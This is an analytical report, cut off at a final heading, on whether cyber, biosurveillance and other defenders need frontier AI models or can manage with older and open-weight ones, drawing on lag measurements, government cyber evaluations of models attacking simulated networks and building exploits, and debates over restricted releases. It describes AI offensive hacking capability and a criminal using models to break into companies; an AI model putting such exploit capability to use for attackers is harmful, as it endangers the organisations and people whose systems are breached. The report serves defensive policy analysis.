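# Which Defensive Security Tasks Need Frontier AI and Which Tolerate Older Models

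## What it means to be behind the frontier, and how far behind defenders are

Organisations that protect computer networks, public health, public debate or armed forces now give part of that work to general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many of them use models that are months or years older than the best one, because they cannot pay for it, run their systems on networks with no internet connection, or are not among the customers its developer has chosen. On some tasks the older model may make no difference, and on others it may let an attacker through. Telling these tasks apart starts with defining the frontier and measuring how far behind it defenders are.

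### Terms and fields

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The developer of the best one may keep it in-house or offer it only to chosen users. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and run on their own machines. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models: Kimi from Moonshot AI, GLM from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), and DeepSeek from the company of the same name. A *closed model* stays on servers that its developer controls, and customers reach it through the developer's interface. *Lag* is the time between the release of the first model to reach a level of ability and when a given defender can use a model of that level. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up the work and checks its output. The same model can do much better in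 one harness than in another, which complicates every comparison below.

Four fields of defence matter here. Cyber defence means finding and fixing software flaws and catching intruders in networks. Biosurveillance watches for disease outbreaks, for example in hospital records or sewage. A related task, screening DNA orders, aims to stop anyone from buying the DNA needed to make a pathogen. Disinformation detection looks for false or covertly coordinated content and the accounts that spread it. Military command support helps commanders and their staffs sift intelligence and draw up and compare plans.

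### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and finding the date when a closed model first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for the major releases since May 2024, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December 2026, when Raschka made his count, the lag had grown to 93 days, though neither model had changed. Lag grows by a day every day until a better model comes out, for a hospital's model as much as for Moonshot's.

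Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gets a similar result on its own general index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average lag at four months for the first five months of 2026, compared with three months in the institute's October 2025 count. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a separate tally from June 2026, shows that the lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months.

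The lag in cyber skills is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, October 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between two OpenAI models from the spring, GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

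Using its own cyber tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI's December update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's best model of June.

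Progress is uneven, so a lag in months is a poor guide to the difference in ability. In April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had ever measured. A defender four months behind the frontier was missing rather little in March but much more in May, because the gap then included those jumps.

### Longer tasks, longer lag

The size of the lag depends heavily on the task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and found it almost level with OpenAI's GPT-5 on a test of knowledge, at 89.3 per cent against 89.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0 per cent and GPT-5 scored 73.5.

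AISI's July results show that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, was further behind the best closed models on a long task than on short ones. The short tasks were 70 exercises in single skills such as web security or cryptography, ranging from a level that a data analyst could manage to one that requires ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each exercise. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February 2026, a lag of four months. The long task was an attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. Similarly, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short exercises, but did worse on the network than a second-tier Anthropic model released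 seven months earlier.

Length seems to matter more here than difficulty, since GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on the short exercises at all four levels of difficulty. Small errors matter more in a long task because the model has to follow a plan and recover from its mistakes over many steps. But AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short exercises, because it has few such networks and a model that stalls at a given step may lack either the cyber skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

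Kimi K3 trails the leading US models on the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, came out in July, a week after Moonshot released the model. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole path once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. Later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, as the trade outlet TechInformed noted, so the gap between 17 and 28.5 is larger than it looks.

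The second test in the assessment was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. It scores how far the model gets towards a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) compares Kimi K3's score with the leading US models' average of 76.2. On the last and most serious milestone, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, the US models succeeded with 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 succeeded with none. A separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was far steadier than GLM-5.2 over long tasks but had no verified solution on the hardest set.

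Two features of the tests weaken the comparison for a defender. AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which limits how well the results predict real attacks but doesn't change the models' ranking.

### Why the true gap is probably wider

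Many published estimates of the lag rely on public tests, which probably flatter open-weight models because developers know what is on them and can train towards them, even unintentionally. Writing on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, argues that an average over many tests can hide one on which two models differ dramatically. He suspects that the popular Artificial Analysis index has become somewhat unrepresentative of the true frontier. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model scored 55 on that index when it appeared in October 2026. Only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher, at 58, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Taken at face value, these scores suggest almost no lag. Tests also stop distinguishing the best models once those models nearly max them out. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found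 that such tests had hidden a large gap in cyber skill between the top models.

Tests on real work also suggest a wider gap. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Frontier closed models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those, according to Mantell and Stewart. Eleven tasks from one research institute are thin evidence, however, and AISI thinks its own setup slightly understated the abilities of open-weight models because it did not tune its harness to them, which would make the gap look wider than it is. On balance, the case for a wider gap looks stronger for tasks that are long and unlike public tests, as much security work is.

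Unreleased models add to the gap. Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, and he notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Outsiders mostly cannot know how much earlier, but the dates are known in one case. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, so that they could find flaws before attackers had anything similar. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model could also build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, though CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 two weeks before. Defenders outside the selected group who had only open-weight models had to wait those months for a similar capability.

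### Why institutions trail the best free models

All these figures describe the best open-weight model on the day of measurement. Few hospitals or ministries run that model, for reasons that have little to do with the pace of research.

Price is the most obvious reason defenders use models behind the frontier, and it often pushes them towards open-weight models. One full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the exercises that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. That 45-fold difference is trivial for a single investigation, but it decides which model a security team uses to read every alert and code change.

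Hardware also keeps some defenders behind the frontier. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Even at half a byte per parameter, it fills 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than forty times what a top consumer graphics card holds. Defenders can get its weights for free but must pay for the machines to run them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year (listed in Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). A clinic with one good workstation can therefore expect to be up to a year behind, before counting any administrative delays.

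Closed networks narrow the choice further. Military commands and some government laboratories keep sensitive data on systems that cannot connect to a supplier's servers, so they need a model that runs on their own systems. Open-weight models suit them because no data goes back to the developer, and the developer cannot withdraw or alter the model. Withdrawal has been a real concern since June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to cut off its best models worldwide. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and many of these institutions are not allowed to use them. The best American open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, nearly twice the lag of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

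Approval is the last step and may add the most delay. Before a public body uses a model on real cases, it has to buy the model, test it, check its security and sign off on it, then repeat the process for the next model. Attackers have no such procedure. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a critic's argument that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

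These delays add up. Let *L* be how far the best model an institution may use lags the frontier, *A* the time the institution needs to approve a model, and *T* the time between replacements. If the institution always picks the best permitted model, it is *L + A* behind on the first day of use and *L + A + T* behind just before the next replacement. For example, suppose a laboratory accepts only American open-weight models (*L* is about six months), needs six months for approval and replaces its model once a year. Even if nobody there is careless, the laboratory will be between one and two years behind the frontier, and eighteen months behind on average.

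### One year and two years behind

It therefore makes sense to consider lags of one year and two years. In December 2026, a defender one year behind has models from late 2025, and a defender two years behind has models from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering were only just arriving. The scores below come from Epoch AI's general index, except the score for Claude Fable 5.2, which comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

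| Standing in December 2026 | Typical models | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At the public frontier | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |
| One year behind | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 150 and 154 |
| Two years behind | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 129 for GPT-4o |

The figures come from different editions of the index, so small differences mean little. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average. A defender one year behind in December trails by 20 to 24 points, and one two years behind trails by about 45. A model with the same score as Claude Opus 4.5 has been free since April 2026, when Zhipu published GLM-5.1. Defenders still using models at that level in December are doing so because of hardware, rules or habit.

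The second year behind the frontier makes a large difference in cyber skills. In figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared the best public models across eighteen months on a realistic simulated attack on a company. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model of autumn 2024, which made almost no progress and belongs to the two-years-behind class.

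## The case for giving defenders the newest models first

If defenders lose so much ability with each year of lag, the obvious remedy is to give them every new frontier model before anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI have built release policies on that idea. The argument is that attackers will soon be able to do whatever the best model can do now. Some defensive work is a race against them, and defenders who have the best model early can do that work before attackers gain the same abilities.

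### Two release policies

In April, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the recipients were eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to search their own code for flaws, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's stated reason was that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to people not committed to using them safely.

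In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but defenders now use them routinely to secure open-source software. The researchers are less confident about the transition, when attackers could gain more than defenders if laboratories release models carelessly. A limited release is meant to secure the most important systems during that period.

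OpenAI gives access to more people. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced a plan for vetted access after its models' success rate on hacking exercises had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in three months. The programme opened in February 2026, and *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes its priority as "getting our most capable models and tools in the hands of defenders first". Vetted users meet fewer refusals, which matters because a request to find flaws in code reads the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker.

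By April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those who passed the strictest checks could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less and can examine compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposes identity checks and objective criteria instead. Anthropic initially chose which organisations got access, based on how much depends on their software. It added about 150 organisations in June, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

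### Why attackers catch up

The theory behind both policies predates them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expresses a model's performance as *p = f(i)*, where *i* is the money its developer spends on computing power for training. Better chips and algorithms raise *f* every year, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance.

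Suppose a dangerous ability, such as writing exploits, appears once a model's performance passes some threshold. The biggest spenders reach it first, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. By then the biggest spenders have stronger models, which they can use to find flaws before anyone exploits them with weaker ones. Their lead grows if they raise their budgets faster than everyone else, as they have done. Publishing a model's weights shrinks that lead, because nobody else then has to pay to train the model.

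In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues from this trend against trying to prevent the spread of AI abilities indefinitely. To monitor the current best model, a government can watch a few enormous computing clusters. But to stop people from getting a fixed ability, such as help for a novice in attacking a power grid, it has to watch more people every year, until it is watching everyone with a gaming computer. Toner calls the period between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its general spread an *adaptation buffer*, in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. AISI likewise writes that the lag of open-weight models gives defenders a "preparation time".

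Toner's proposal relies less on AI than the case for giving defenders the newest models first does. Her examples of preparation include stockpiling protective equipment, training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. She thinks using frontier models against weaker ones can work "to some extent in some cases", as one part of the effort. She would lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases somewhat and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, such as by testing how much a model helps novices.

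Events in 2026 support the claim that attackers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. AISI's tests showed that Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5 by November. States may have been even quicker. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, most assessments hold that China either already has such abilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year.

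Critics cite the same speed as an argument against the policy. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from criminals an "unwinnable battle". He describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Those models were already behind the frontier, and Uren thinks the hacker could now do as well with a free model on his own computer. He wants governments to focus on improving security across the public and private sectors. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation of US experts, also suggests that controlled access may give defenders more time but is unlikely to last.

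People who want defenders to get the newest models first can accept most of this objection, since they promised only a delay. Uren's hacker shows that ordinary break-ins no longer need a frontier model, but that is little evidence about flaws that only a frontier model can find. The objection is much stronger against any plan that relies on restrictions holding for years.

### Where being first matters

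A head start is only worth having if work done early lasts, and repairing software flaws is the best example of such work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview and used it to fix 271 flaws in a single release. Its paper *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "The defects are finite". A flaw that Mozilla repairs is gone for every attacker, however good the attacker's model becomes. The paper also argues that attackers have so far profited from flaws that skilled people could find and machines could not, because an attacker can spend months of costly labour looking for a single one. A model that finds those flaws cheaply removes that advantage. Mozilla adds that people must still be able to understand the code. If AI writes software too complex for that, the supply of flaws may grow as fast as the ability to find them.

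Pilz and colleagues explain where a defenders' lead matters less. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model performs no better. A simple language model in a content filter may already catch most harmful phrases, so defenders would gain almost nothing from a stronger one. Other fields may favour the attacker so heavily that a lead doesn't help. Even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Most of the evidence for serving defenders first comes from software, and applying it to biology requires a separate argument.

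The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that attackers still need bugs and defenders still have to find and patch them, so there are better strategies than rationing the leading tools. If AI makes the contest faster, that partly supports early access, because starting first matters more. But a model that speeds up finding flaws more than patching them gives defenders a long list of flaws and little protection. Anthropic wrote in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

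### Who gets the head start

The early programmes reached few defenders. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Membership therefore covered at most about one in a thousand of them. This understates the programme's reach, because a repair to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it. But such repairs don't fix the old custom software that a hospital or water company may rely on.

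In May 2025, before Glasswing existed, Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, introduced the term *differential access* for shaping who can use cyber-capable models so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The strategy combines restricting the strongest models with actively getting useful tools to defenders. They also proposed a small coalition of AI developers and companies such as Apple and CrowdStrike, both of which later joined Glasswing.

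Yet Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, think that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection where it is needed most. They compare restricted access to a quarantine, which buys time but doesn't cure anyone. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities run old systems, struggle to hire security staff and need people who can supervise a new tool without disrupting the service. Security vendors have little reason to build products for such small and varied customers. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide who needs help first, pay for tools that fit those customers' systems, and send engineers to install them. They cite a US health agency that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals. In a companion memo, *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call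 for a federal programme because the companies' own are too limited in scope.

Eligibility has since become much wider. In August Anthropic extended defenders' access to Mythos 5 and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers:

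| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Default limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

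Defenders need no vetting to review code, patch known flaws or sort alerts, because Anthropic's generally available models do these tasks. This makes the complaint that only a chosen few may apply much weaker, but practical barriers remain. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data, which is awkward for an institution that keeps its data on a closed network. Security firms may use the models to serve customers, with separate approval, but they may not yet sell a product that lets customers instruct the model directly.

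### Whom withholding delays

Restricting a model also keeps it from defenders outside the programme. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this cost mathematically. It distinguishes sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunists who use whatever is free and easy. Sophisticated attackers can get a similar model in other ways, such as through theft or a foreign release, but ordinary defenders often can't.

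In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute for the withheld AI model at a random time. Sophisticated attackers do so at rate *a* and ordinary defenders at rate *b*, so their average waits are 1/*a* and 1/*b* years. The baseline sets *a* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*at*) for attackers and e^(−*bt*) for defenders, or 39 and 50 per cent after one year. Releasing the AI model adds ability only to people who still have no substitute, so if it is equally useful to both groups, releasing it after a year would help defenders more. Withholding it gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over ordinary defenders exactly when *a* is greater than *b*.

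That result doesn't mean developers should publish. Opportunists have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the full ability at once, and nobody can recall published weights. An ability may also be worth more in attack than in defence. Commey therefore compares the total benefits and harms of four policies: keeping control of the model, giving chosen defenders a period of exclusive use before publishing it, publishing it at once with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. Glasswing resembles the second policy, except that Anthropic has not promised to publish the weights, and rivals' releases end the exclusivity instead.

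Exclusive use gives a head start only if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the period ends. If they deploy it at rate *d* and the period lasts *w* years, the chance of success is

*d* / (*d* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *a*)*w*))

The fraction is the chance that defenders beat attackers with no time limit. The bracket is the chance that at least one side finishes within the period. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A year of exclusive use then succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely help.

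In a less extreme example, speeding up defenders helps more than extending their exclusive access. Suppose that attackers and defenders both need six months on average, which is near the lag AISI has measured, though attackers may need more or less time than that. Six months of exclusive use would succeed 43 per cent of the time. Doubling the period to a year raises that to only 49 per cent, while keeping it at six months but cutting the defenders' average to two months raises it to 74 per cent.

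With Commey's baseline values, exclusive use followed by release scores best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. When he tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, exclusive use in 31.3 per cent, permanent control in 18.3 per cent and release with almost no safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, the share for permanent control rises to 32.3 per cent. Nobody has yet measured how fast attackers find substitutes or how fast defenders deploy protection, so the model cannot show whether Anthropic and OpenAI chose well. Commey also notes that a laboratory earns money from controlled access whether or not it improves security, and may therefore restrict more than the public interest requires.

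He would tie any head start to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, because a date shows only that time has passed. The software developer and blogger jyn warned in September that Glasswing was running out of time, because a cheap relative of GLM-5.3 could run on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. jyn still wants approved defenders to have the best models, and calls a blanket ban on them self-defeating. But deployment may be the hardest part to speed up. Many critical systems need a site visit or a carefully staged update before a fix takes effect, and a Linux patch does not protect a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012.

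## The case that older models are good enough

Defenders outside the early-access programmes may be missing less than it seems. Experts who think so make two arguments that people often treat as one. The first is that an older or cheaper model works well enough if the system around it (the harness) is good. The second is that a better model would add little because defenders are short of something else, such as people to repair software. Either can be true without the other. For example, if only the best models could find serious flaws but nobody had time to fix them, no harness would make an older model as good, yet a defender using the older model would lose little. The first argument supports spending on better harnesses, and the second on more repair staff.

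### The system over the model

Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security company AISLE, made the best-known case for the system over the model in April, days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* divides the work into several jobs: picking out the code worth examining, spotting the flaw, weeding out false positives, writing the patch and, sometimes, building an exploit. A model that is good at one may be poor at another.

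Fort lists four inputs to this work: intelligence per token (a token is the fragment of text in which models read and write), tokens per dollar, tokens per second, and the security expertise built into the harness and the organisation that runs it. He thinks Mythos Preview maximises the first, and that a defender with a weaker model can make up for it with the other three. In *System Over Model*, Fort guessed at the price of Mythos and estimated that GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, cost about a hundredth as much per token. A defender can therefore have a cheap model read every file, while someone paying for the best model has to choose which files it reads. Fort expects "a thousand adequate detectives" searching everywhere to find more than one brilliant detective who must guess where to look.

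In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort restated the argument in June and called finding flaws "more like search than an IQ test". He also points out that Anthropic relies on a system too. It has Claude rank a project's files by how likely they are to contain flaws, runs many copies of the model in parallel and filters the results.

Fort concedes that Mythos is almost certainly stronger at general reasoning and at building exploits. But he thinks defenders rarely need exploits, because every flaw they repair is one fewer that an attacker can combine with others. Exploits can still help defenders, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, and AISLE itself announced "proof of exploitability" as a product feature in October.

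Some support comes from outside AISLE. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a harness by the researcher Niels Provos, in which one agent keeps a journal and uses it to decide which specialised agent to call next. Provos used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 to reproduce the kind of results reported for frontier models.

But cheap models can be new. GPT-5.4-nano and all three of Provos's models came out in 2026, so their results are weak evidence of what a defender can do with a model from 2024. AISLE's own record is weak evidence too, because the company combines closed models with open-weight ones it has trained further, and public credits for its discoveries name AISLE, not the model.

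### What each party sells

Most of those publishing evidence on this question gain from a particular answer. AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes flaws and can run on a customer's own hardware. Nichols (2026), in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*, reported in November that the Canadian AI company Cohere had completed its purchase of AISLE. Cohere sells its own language models, so it now benefits if customers think they don't need a rival's best model. Semgrep and Vidoc also sell security systems. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models and gain when customers think they need the newest ones.

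Some of the commentators also have commercial interests. Phil Venables, quoted below, is a partner at Ballistic Ventures, which invests in security companies. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone paid to test systems by attacking them), says that Bruce Schneier, a security writer who has cited AISLE's results, apparently advises the company, judging by LinkedIn.

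These interests are a reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check. Software maintainers decide whether the flaws AISLE reports are real, so its count of confirmed flaws is more reliable than its explanation of them. Semgrep is in the same business but still published results that count against AISLE's argument. It also found that its own kind of tool, which picks out suspicious code before a model reads it, improves the results, a finding it called "not unwelcome".

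### From one function to a whole codebase

AISLE's first tests made the task much narrower than it is in practice. Fort gave each model the function that contained the flaw, often with a hint about what to look for, and he calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do alone. He defends this setup by arguing that a good harness produces the same narrow context by itself.

Semgrep disagrees, arguing in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) that discovering a flaw is "orders of magnitude harder" than verifying one that someone else has found. When its researchers gave five models whole files and no hints, none found the flaws reliably. By then, Fort had built a simple scanner that read the whole core of the FreeBSD operating system without being told where to look and found real flaws. He admits it would probably miss most of the harder flaws AISLE had found by other means.

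A little arithmetic shows what the disagreement turns on. If a cheap model has a chance *p* of noticing a given flaw each time it reads the code, and the readings are independent, the chance that it notices the flaw at least once in *n* readings is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a cheaper model has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw in one reading, fifty readings will find it 92 per cent of the time. At a hundredth of the price per reading, all fifty cost half as much as one reading by the expensive model. If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, fifty readings will find the flaw 5 per cent of the time, and if the model can't find it at all, more readings won't help. These figures assume that readings are independent, but a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Mixing different models reduces this problem, and both AISLE and Semgrep recommend it.

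Fort thinks many serious flaws take "surprisingly low" intelligence to detect. His tests support this for some flaws, but nobody knows how many important flaws cheap models cannot detect. The penetration tester notes that the flaw AISLE's scanner rediscovered was a textbook case, and that Fort does not claim to have rediscovered the subtler of the two flaws in his first tests.

Repeated reading also multiplies false positives. The FreeBSD code that Fort scanned has about 35,000 files. If a model raised a false alarm on one file in a hundred, each pass would produce 350, and fifty passes could produce 17,500. The harness has to filter out many of these, and one of Fort's comparisons suggests that it can. On its own, OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b wrongly reported a flaw in repaired code on all three attempts. With several rounds of checking added, it made no such mistake in three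 attempts, but it missed the real flaw once in three.

The comparison with Mythos is incomplete on false alarms, because Anthropic has not published a rate for the model's raw output. Schneier and David Lie asked for that rate in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security. They also expect models to do worst on software unlike their training data, such as medical devices and industrial controls, unless the user knows the field. A hospital would therefore need expertise to make up for an older model, and expertise is what it finds hardest to buy.

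### Shortages outside the model

The second argument is based on how much work defenders already have. Phil Venables, formerly head of security at Google Cloud, told Axios in June (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*) that a company without access to Mythos could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on its own code and find "a ton of vulnerabilities". If he is right, older models can find enough flaws to keep most companies busy, but they may still miss the ones an attacker would choose.

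Like Anthropic, Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, argued in the summer of 2026 that checking and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Several open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to send them flaws more slowly. Aspen Digital warns that a government programme which hands out models without staff to check their output "delivers noise without signal", and says the programme should also provide worked examples and training. It wants the government to widen access to models and harnesses while relieving the shortage of repair capacity, and does not conclude that older models are good enough.

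How much a better model helps also depends on the system a defender has to protect. Schneier and Barath Raghavan sort systems by how hard their flaws are to find, verify and patch in Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Apart from flaws that software can already find, verify and patch automatically, they describe three kinds:

| Flaws | Example | Main obstacle for the defender |
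|---|---|---|
| Hard to find, easy to verify and patch | Web applications built from standard parts | Finding the flaw |
| Easy to find, hard or impossible to patch | Household appliances, industrial equipment | Installing a fix |
| Easy to find in code, hard to verify | Large systems made of thousands of services | Telling real flaws from false positives |

A better model clearly helps with the first kind and may help with the third. Schneier and Raghavan recommend a strict firewall for equipment that nobody can patch, and they want each part of an interconnected system to have only the access it needs. Neither measure requires a language model. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC gave Axios similar advice, such as controlling who can log in to what, and said it applies whether or not a company has access to the best models.

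The broadest version of the argument concerns institutions and data. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, when their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Most of about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them still used decades-old statistics.

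Their example from medicine also applies to disease surveillance. The health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. A more powerful model trained on the same records would probably have learned the same shortcut.

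Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the main defences against misuse belong outside the models. For example, they recommend email filters, browser protections and staff training against phishing, because a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. But they write that powerful AI tools often shift the balance towards defenders, and they do not argue that defenders should settle for old models.

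### When attackers improve

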